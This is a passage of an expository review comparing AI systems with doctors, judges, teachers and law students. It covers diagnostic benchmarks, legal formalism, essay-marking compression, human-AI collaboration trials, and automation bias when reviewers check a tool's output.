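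Since LLMs ran much of the test, the team had doctors check their work. The doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, but none gave away the answer. They disagreed with the automated grader on five of 112 sampled diagnoses, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. These checks make it unlikely that lenient grading explains the AI's high scores.

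Microsoft's entrant, MAI-DxO, is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading theory. The other two watch costs and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. An LLM without the panel suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked whether the patient had drunk any sanitiser, then confirmed the diagnosis with a blood test, for a total of $795.

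The 2025 version of the test put doctors at a disadvantage. The 21 participants, all generalists, could not use search engines or other online sources, because the team feared the doctors would find the published cases. They could not ask a colleague either. They got 20 percent of the diagnoses right, and the best doctor got 41 percent.

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* in October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time some doctors could use textbooks and online references, and the test added a second set of more ordinary emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores.

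| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% with references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Doctors scored 14 points higher on the complex cases when they could use references, so the earlier ban had exaggerated the gap, but MAI-DxO still led by 47 points. It led by 33 points on the typical cases, which weakens the objection that it is good only at rare diseases. The LLM inside the system seems to matter more than the panel. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, attributes much of the improvement to better underlying models and names OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the strongest of those tested.

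None of the patients in the complex cases is healthy or has a harmless complaint, a limitation that Nori and colleagues acknowledge. A system that looked for a rare disease in everyone would do well on these cases, but in a clinic it would send many healthy people for scans and biopsies. The cases cannot measure how often that would happen.

### Which doctors to compare with

Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians and included no specialist teams, although a generalist would normally refer a patient with a baffling illness to a specialist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the fair comparison is with one doctor or a whole hospital.

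The relevant comparison depends on who would otherwise make the decision. For a remote clinic with one family doctor, it is the generalists' score. A teaching hospital would want to know how MAI-DxO compares with its own specialists, which Microsoft's scores do not show.

The result of a test can depend on which experts take part. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compares three LLMs with two doctors in a small test of prenatal medicine. The less senior doctor got 80 percent of the questions right, a lower score than any of the models. The chief physician did better than all three on questions that required clinical reasoning. Two doctors are too few to represent their ranks, but a study that had recruited only the less senior one would have reported that every model outperformed the doctor.

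Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients would talk to MAI-DxO and researchers would compare its assessments with doctors'. The study would replace the gatekeeper with real patients, who forget things and describe their symptoms badly.

### Judges and the letter of the law

Everyone in medicine agrees that a correct diagnosis is better than a wrong one, but people in law disagree about whether the best judge is the one who follows the rule most closely.

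Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Other researchers had already given the case to 31 American federal judges, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) notes that law students also took part in that experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Legally, only the precedent should have affected the outcome.

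GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and hardly at all on sympathy, much as the law students' decisions had. The federal judges had done the opposite and let sympathy influence them. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Lawyers call GPT-4o's approach *formalism*, which means deciding a case by the stated rule, without regard to sympathy or consequences. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a second experiment, on choice of law, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while federal judges followed it in 52 percent, about the same as choosing at random if there are only two laws to choose from.

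Posner and Saran think the judges' departures from the law may be a strength, and they do not conclude that the models are better judges. Legislators and earlier courts cannot foresee every case, and a judge who senses that a rule would produce an injustice can find a way around it. According to a newspaper column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the war crimes result reveals either the judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom".

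Some of the departures were plainly unwise. In the choice-of-law experiment, judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Leniency towards a likeable war criminal is also hard to defend, since the victims suffered just as much. A departure is more likely to be wise if the judge could justify it openly in a written opinion and other judges would make it in the same circumstances. The 52 percent figure includes both such departures and mistakes.

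The experiments also covered only part of a judge's work. Rapoport (2025), writing with a federal judge, explains that the judges and GPT-4o had the same packet of facts, briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. Neither had to find the relevant law or decide which witness to believe. The researchers also needed a case in which they could say what the law required, which isn't possible in many of the appeals that lawyers consider worth fighting.

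Irrelevant influences can still sway an AI judge that ignores sympathy. In simulated trials in 2026, AI judges favoured the side with the stronger advocate. Human judges presumably do too, and a good advocate may simply present better arguments. But a litigant who cannot afford a good lawyer would gain little from a judge that ignores sympathy and rewards skilful advocacy.

### Marking essays

Researchers usually test an AI marker by comparing its marks with people's marks for the same essays. A Cambridge-led study from May 2026, for example, used 761 psychology essays. LLMs tend to mark higher than people do. If a model gave every essay five marks too many, a university could subtract five from each.

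*Compression*, where marks bunch in the middle of the scale, is harder to correct. Weak essays score too high and strong ones too low. Francis and colleagues have studied it in AI marking. The invented marks below show why it matters. They use the scale common in British universities, where 70 earns a first, 60 an upper second, 50 a lower second and 40 a third.

| Essay | Lecturer's mark | Compressed mark | Change of class |
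|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 53 | third to lower second |
| B | 52 | 57 | none |
| C | 60 | 60 | none |
| D | 68 | 63 | none |
| E | 78 | 67 | first to upper second |

Both sets of marks average 60 and rank the essays in the same order. A study that reported only averages and correlations would therefore not show that the best student has dropped below a first and the weakest has risen above a third.

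A university could try to stretch the marks out again. In this example the compressed marks are about 0.4 times as far from 60 as the lecturer's, so the university would multiply each mark's distance from 60 by 2.5. That would also multiply the model's random errors by 2.5, so an error of two marks would become an error of five.

Compressing marks toward the middle can make a marker look reliable. Suppose lecturers gave 80 percent of a class between 55 and 65. A program that gave everyone 60 without reading a word would be within five marks of the lecturers 80 percent of the time. A sepsis tool that never raises an alert can look accurate in the same way. Researchers have to check the strongest and weakest essays separately to detect the problem.

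In another approach, *comparative judgement*, a reader picks the better of two essays instead of marking each one. After many such choices by different readers, a statistical model gives each essay a score. If essay A has score *a* and essay B has score *b*, the usual model puts the chance that a reader prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a lead of one point means 73 percent, and a lead of two means 88 percent. An AI model that tends to avoid very high or very low marks can still pick the better of two essays, so compression is less of a danger.

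No More Marking, Christodoulou and Wheadon's company, has tested AI on comparative judgements. The company sells this kind of product, so a repeat by independent researchers would carry more weight. If two teachers chose the same essay in 80 percent of pairs, and a model agreed with a teacher equally often, the model would be about as good a stand-in for a teacher as another teacher. But no trial of this kind can prove that the choices are right, because teachers and the model may share a bias, such as being too easily impressed by length.

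### What the scores mean

The three fields use different kinds of reference answer, so a high score means something different in each.

| Task | Reference answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency diagnosis | Final diagnosis, agreed by two doctors from the full record | The record may miss diseases that nobody tested for |
| Complex journal cases | Published diagnosis | No healthy patients |
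| Legal appeals | The result the law requires | Assumes that a judge should always follow the rule |
| Essays | Marks or choices by human readers | Cannot show that a system marks better than people |

The medical tests provide the best evidence that AI can outperform professionals, because their reference answers draw on facts learned after the first examination. Those answers are still imperfect. If a patient in Boston had a disease that the treating doctors never considered and that did no obvious harm later, a model that correctly suggested it would have lost marks. This resembles the problem of selective labels in bail, but it is milder in medicine because an untreated illness often becomes apparent.

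In law, GPT-5's perfect score shows that it applied the rules more reliably than the judges did. Only someone who already thinks judges should be formalists would count that as better judging. In education, a perfect score would mean the system had reproduced the human markers' opinions, including their mistakes.

All these tests relied on text, which is a bigger drawback in some tasks than in others. Brodeur and colleagues point out that doctors also use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient seems. Adam Hart saw the catheter, but a model working from records would have had that information only if someone had written it down.

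Appeal judges lose less information when a test gives them only written material, because they work mainly from documents anyway. A trial judge who has to decide whether a witness is lying would lose much more. In essay marking, the text is what is being marked, and many universities hide the student's name so that the marker knows nothing else. This protects students from favouritism, but a person or program that has never seen a student's earlier work is less likely to notice that somebody else wrote the essay.

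## Experiments with professionals who use an AI tool

Hospitals and law firms usually give an AI tool to a doctor or lawyer, who then makes the decision. Researchers can compare the professional using the tool with the professional alone or with the tool alone, and the two comparisons often lead to different conclusions. For example, a tool that scores 90 percent by itself might raise doctors' scores from 70 to 80 percent. The doctors would do better with the tool than without it, but still worse than the tool alone.

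A hospital that must keep a doctor in charge mainly needs to know whether doctors do better with the tool than without it. But some people argue that professionals should have the final say because people and machines do best together. They are also claiming that the pair does better than the tool alone.

### Three trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early randomised trial, run in late 2023 with 50 American doctors. All could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical site UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Each doctor had an hour for up to six unpublished vignettes adapted from real patients. For each, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, then chose a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

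The doctors' median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 alone three times. Its median score was 92 percent, and they estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

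GPT-4 had some advantages when it worked alone. The researchers had refined their instructions to it over several attempts, whereas nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used an LLM at most once before. Most of the points were for listing and justifying possible diagnoses, which LLMs do thoroughly, so the 16-point lead does not mean 16 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients.

The same group tested treatment decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The 92 doctors worked through five cases and received new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0 percent on average, compared with 35.7 percent for those without it and 43.7 percent for GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 therefore did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although the confidence interval for that comparison ran from 9 points worse to 7 points better.

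Doctors with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and tended to write longer answers. Adjusting for length reduced their estimated advantage from 6.5 points to 3.7. The scoring also gave credit for good suggestions but deducted nothing for bad ones. In a separate check, 7.7 percent of answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5 percent of those written without it had the potential for severe harm.

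Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), suspected that the diagnosis trial had failed because of the way doctors used GPT-4. They kept its vignettes and scoring but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor:

1. The doctor and GPT-4 each analyse the case. One group of doctors read GPT-4's analysis first, and the other group wrote down their own answers first.
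2. GPT-4 puts both sets of diagnoses in one table, notes who proposed each, and comments on the evidence for and against it. Doctors who had read GPT-4's analysis first could skip this step.
3. The doctor can question GPT-4 or argue with it before giving a final answer.

The table gives medians for the diagnosis trial and averages for the other two.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
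|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Redesigned workflow, 70 doctors | 75% | 85% (GPT-4 first), 82% (GPT-4 second) | 87% |

With the new workflow, both groups scored higher than doctors working alone, and neither differed significantly from GPT-4 alone. The 75 percent score for doctors working alone came from the answers that the second group wrote before seeing GPT-4's analysis, not from a separate control group. Some of that group's improvement to 82 percent may therefore have come from looking at the case again.

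Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the gains, but the trial cannot establish this because no group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The doctors also had more experience with chatbots than those in the earlier trial, which could have contributed to the gains.

### Whose opinion comes first

Doctors who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 3 points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, they scored 8.9 points higher, which was statistically significant.

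Either order can cause *anchoring*, in which people's opinions shift towards one they have already seen. Doctors who read the software's answer first may stop looking for alternatives. This improves their scores when the software is usually right, as it was here, but it also makes them more likely to accept its mistakes.

Everett and colleagues found that GPT-4 was similarly influenced by doctors' answers, even though it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer, compared with 3 percent when it had not. When GPT-4 repeats a doctor's diagnoses in this way, its agreement gives the doctor false reassurance.

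A hospital could reduce both problems by having the software analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, and showing the doctor the result only after they have written that answer. The trial did not test this arrangement. Even with the order it did test, a second opinion from GPT-4 raised scores for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and lowered them in 12.

### Good advice that doctors did not take

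Doctors have also done worse than newer models that they were using. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) added a trial to *First, do NOHARM* in 2026. In the trial, 101 generalist doctors each wrote plans for six cases adapted from questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They worked on two cases with ordinary resources, two with access to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The scoring penalised them for making harmful recommendations and for omitting useful ones.

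Doctors did better with AI than without it, but still scored below the leading models alone. One reason, visible in the chat records, is that the doctors' plans left out many appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. When doctors used GPT-5.4, they sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case.

Adding all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to the doctors' own plans would have produced a higher score than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 achieved, so the doctors must have thought of useful things that GPT-5.4 missed. Some of the doctors' omissions may not have been errors of judgement, because the automated grader often marked a step as missing when a plan implied it without stating it.

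Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with extracts from its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

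The published figures make it possible to work out how often each side was right before the doctors changed anything.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

CORA alone was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5 percent, so the doctors would have done better on average by always accepting its answer. At least one of the two, doctor or CORA, was right in 692 cases, or 94 percent, so a doctor who always knew which to believe would have done better than either alone. In practice, the doctors took CORA's correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases where their own answer was wrong. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and CORA was wrong.

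Doctors were more likely to follow CORA when its sources seemed to support its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When they thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they took correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they thought none did. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Doctors who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, so the figures do not prove that the sources changed their minds.

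### Why an accurate tool did not help radiologists

Algorithm aversion may be one reason why professionals paired with AI tools do worse than the tools alone. In 2015, the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described a form of it in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In a large experiment, radiologists gave AI too little weight, but they also made a second error that trusting the tool more would not fix.

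In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the experiment measured how closely the radiologists' estimates agreed with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

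The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When they could see the AI's estimates, the average gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 percent, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent. AI assistance improved the radiologists' estimates when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made them worse when its prediction was uncertain.

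Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to the radiologists' estimates, using *odds*, the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. In simplified form:

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading) + 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence)

A radiologist who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. These radiologists gave their own reading nearly full weight and the AI's about a quarter. The harm came from treating the AI's evidence as independent when both readings came from the same X-ray, which meant the radiologists counted some of the evidence twice. Giving the AI too little weight could not alone have made their judgements worse than ignoring it, because underweighting good evidence still moves a judgement in the right direction.

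Suppose that 20 percent of patients have a certain condition, or odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. This raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. The AI also reports 50 percent, and the radiologist does not know why. It may have detected the same shadow, in which case the probability should stay at 50 percent. Or it may have detected a separate sign that is just as informative, which should raise the odds fourfold again, to 16 to 4, or 80 percent.

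| What the AI detected | Correct estimate | Radiologist who gives the AI full weight as independent evidence | Radiologist with the weights in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 80% | 59% |
| A separate sign | 80% | 80% | 59% |

A typical radiologist in the experiment would say 59 percent in both situations, which is too high for the shared shadow and too low for the separate sign. Training radiologists to trust the AI more would correct the estimate for the separate sign, but it would also raise the estimate for the shared shadow to 80 percent, far above the right answer. Radiologists need to know how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, and they can't learn that from a probability alone.

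The results fit this explanation. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists raised their estimates on average. According to Agarwal and colleagues, correctly combining the same evidence would have lowered them.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also reports that people give AI too little weight, both in a separate experiment and in a new analysis of the radiologists' data. About half of the radiologists did improve with the AI. Daniel Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

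Radiologists may also give AI more or less weight as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed one hospital system's introduction of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30 percent of its positive findings at first but only 12 percent by the second year. They may have learned when the software was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully.

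Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each X-ray, counting both mistakes and the cost of radiologists' time. Their best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's output. The AI read the cases it could classify with high confidence, and radiologists did better on those where its confidence was low. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) announced an editorial in which Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the study's four authors, and the physician Eric Topol also called for separate roles for AI and radiologists.

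This policy depends on how people currently use the AI. If radiologists combined its evidence with their own correctly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to radiologists working with the AI. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, while a radiologist has to look for everything on the image. The AI in the experiment dates from 2019, and radiologists would have less information of their own to add if a newer system could also read the clinical history.

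### Law students with AI assistants

The main trials in law have tested students rather than practising lawyers on tasks such as drafting memos and contracts. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned students to work with or without GPT-4 and had the results graded blind. GPT-4 improved the quality of the work only slightly and inconsistently, but made students much faster. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained the most.

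Newer tools also improved quality. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested o1-preview, an early version of the OpenAI model that later did well on emergency cases in Boston, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and uses them in its answers. Each of 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025).

Vincent and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50 to 130 percent. Lawyers worry that AI will *hallucinate*, or invent cases or facts. Vincent did not increase the number of such errors in students' work, but Schwarcz and colleagues do not say the same of o1-preview. Its strength was deeper legal analysis, so they suggest combining this kind of model with a search of legal sources.

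Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60 percent in a later trial with about 100 law students. The trial tested o1-preview and Vincent. Law firms helped pay for it, and the tools' makers provided free access. The firms had an interest in faster work, though random assignment and a comparison group make it harder for a funder's interests to affect the result.

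The trials by Choi, Schwarcz and their colleagues compared law students who had AI with law students who did not. They give good evidence that an AI tool helps law students, but cannot show whether the students improved on what the tool would have written alone. Experienced lawyers might gain less than students, since the weakest students benefited most from GPT-4.

### The results of 106 experiments

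Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that tests with different scoring systems can be combined. A positive figure means that the pair did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
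|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| … when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| … when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| … when choosing from fixed options | −0.27 |
| … when creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

The average pair of a person and an AI clearly beat people working alone, with an effect size of *g* = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person with AI would do better than about three-quarters of people without it. But the average pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, and this result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better.

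In one set of experiments, people did two tasks with and without an AI that was 73 percent accurate at each. People classified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. When they tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was less than the AI scored on its own.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. This fits the fact that overrides are useful only if people pick out the cases where the AI is usually wrong, which people who can hardly do the task themselves are unlikely to do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

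The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have tested LLMs like those in the medical and legal trials. Many participants were students or online workers instead of professionals. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The breakdown by whether the person or the AI was better alone may matter more now. As AI systems overtake professionals on more tasks, the AI will be better alone in more pairs, and in these experiments adding a person to such an AI reduced accuracy.

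*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises reviews of newer studies. These reviews, also from 2026, found that clinicians with an LLM outperform clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied, and the reviews warned that journals may be more likely to publish favourable results.

People may have done badly in the older experiments partly because they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first released in December 2025), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. Only 10 of the papers included experiments that gave participants the right answer after each case. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice.

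Pairs that received this feedback had an estimated *g* of +0.12 against the better of the person and the AI working alone, compared with −0.17 for pairs that did not. Neither figure differed clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may help people only if they can find out whether answers explained in that way turn out to be right. But the +0.30 comes from 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero.

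No experiment in the collection randomly assigned which participants received feedback. The studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital could test the effect of feedback by sending biopsy results to a random half of the doctors who use a diagnostic tool. Such a test would be much harder in courts because of selective labels.

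## Whether professionals catch a tool's errors and keep their skills

Review by a professional protects people only if the professional notices the tool's mistakes. Rigissa Megalokonomou, an economist, says in Monash University's *AI blind spot* that the standard reassurance about AI is "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work". It is hard to tell in daily use whether these checks catch mistakes, because often nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many the reviewers correct.

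### Doctors who receive a wrong diagnosis

The computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered, while for the other half the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

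Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given partly flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. The flawed recommendations probably did more harm than these averages suggest, because they appeared in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared.

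No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from help that the second group did not get. A doctor who would have got the case wrong anyway does not show automation bias by accepting a wrong answer. An older experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, did compare clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. When 457 clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI model, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than without AI.

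Experience gives professionals some protection against a tool's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

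| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In Dratsch's study, even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI system too little weight. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished rating that they could accept, while Agarwal's saw a probability and had to produce their own estimate.

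Clinicians make the same mistake with real patients, though less often. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings in which the software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10 percent of the cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, provides more reassuring evidence. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received the chatbot's assessment, and did little better than chance, so the doctors had evidently not copied the assessment wholesale. But the notes could also be similar because doctors ignored the chatbot, and the comparison does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

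### Teachers and a mark of five out of ten

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether reviewers treat a mistake differently when they think a machine made it. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. The researchers randomly varied two things:

- **Who gave the mark.** Teachers read that it came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system.
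- **The direction of the error.** In the harsh condition, four of the pupil's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient condition, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2.

The teachers had a checklist showing which answers were right, so they could work out the fair mark by counting. The study measured the gap between each teacher's mark and the fair one. In the harsh condition, where the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged was three points off, and one who raised it to 7 was one point off.

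| Condition | Fair mark | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from an algorithm | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (not statistically significant) |

The study's main result is that the gap was 22 percent larger when a harsh mark came from an algorithm. That percentage is the adjusted difference of 0.30 points divided by 1.38, not the increase in the number of teachers who missed the error. A difference of 0.30 points is small on a ten-point scale, and the raw difference was smaller, at 0.20 points, or about 14 percent.

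Teachers also left a large part of the error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. Much of what looks like deference to AI may therefore be deference to any mark already on the page.

The estimate for the lenient condition is imprecise, with a confidence interval from −0.63 to +0.41. That range includes effects as large as the one for harsh marks, but an analysis of both conditions together found a significant difference between them.

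On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers' willingness to let AI grade averaged −1.03, and their view of whether it was ethical averaged −1.33. This distrust did not make them more vigilant, partly because most of it concerned AI's inability to take account of a pupil's circumstances, such as illness or an abusive home. Three in four of the written comments that expressed reservations raised this problem. A teacher with that objection may still assume that a computer can count correct answers. One teacher called AI "fair and accurate" in science subjects.

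Goulas and colleagues also think that a strict mark makes an algorithm look competent. In their analysis, beliefs about the grader's ability accounted for about 73 percent of the extra gap in the harsh condition, and beliefs about its responsibility accounted for about 47 percent. These shares overlap because the researchers calculated them separately.

This explanation is doubtful. Teachers in the study rated the colleague as more able than the algorithm in both conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the algorithm's apparent competence swayed them. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

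The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. The teachers most confident with technology are therefore not necessarily the best at checking an automatic grader.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Anchoring probably explains part of the problem, and professionals may not notice it in themselves. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The agents relied on those prices as much as undergraduates did. The students admitted this, while most of the agents insisted they had based their valuations on the property and their own judgement.

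A tool can also reduce the effort people put into looking. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, whom *Black Box Warning* quotes, argued from aviation research that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. A reviewer who presumes the tool is competent has little reason to repeat its work, especially when tired or short of time. The registration of the Pakistani trial on MedPath lists time pressure, fatigue and the feeling of sharing responsibility with the software as likely aggravating factors, but the trial did not test them separately.

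The experiments planted errors much more often than a good tool would make them, in half the vignettes in Pakistan and 30 percent of the later mammograms. Seeing so many errors gives reviewers more chances to become suspicious, whereas they may stop looking when errors are rare. The experiments could therefore make people seem more or less vigilant than they are at work.

The number of errors that get past review equals the number of cases × the tool's error rate × the share of errors the reviewer misses. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 cases.

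| | Errors by the tool | Share the reviewer catches | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, alert reviewer | 300 | 60% | 180 | 120 |
| Good tool, inattentive reviewer | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |

The good tool is far safer even though its reviewer is inattentive. But if a hospital paid someone to read all 1,000 cases, that person would catch only two of the tool's ten errors and approve the other eight.

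### Testing the remedies

Explanations that highlight the part of a scan that influenced an AI have done less than hoped to help reviewers spot its errors. They did little to protect the clinicians in Jabbour's study from biased predictions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5 percent of the time alone, 87.7 percent with an AI prediction and 88.5 percent when highlighting accompanied the prediction. The further gain from highlighting was not statistically significant. Highlighting shows which part of the scan influenced the prediction, but a prediction based on the right part can still be wrong.

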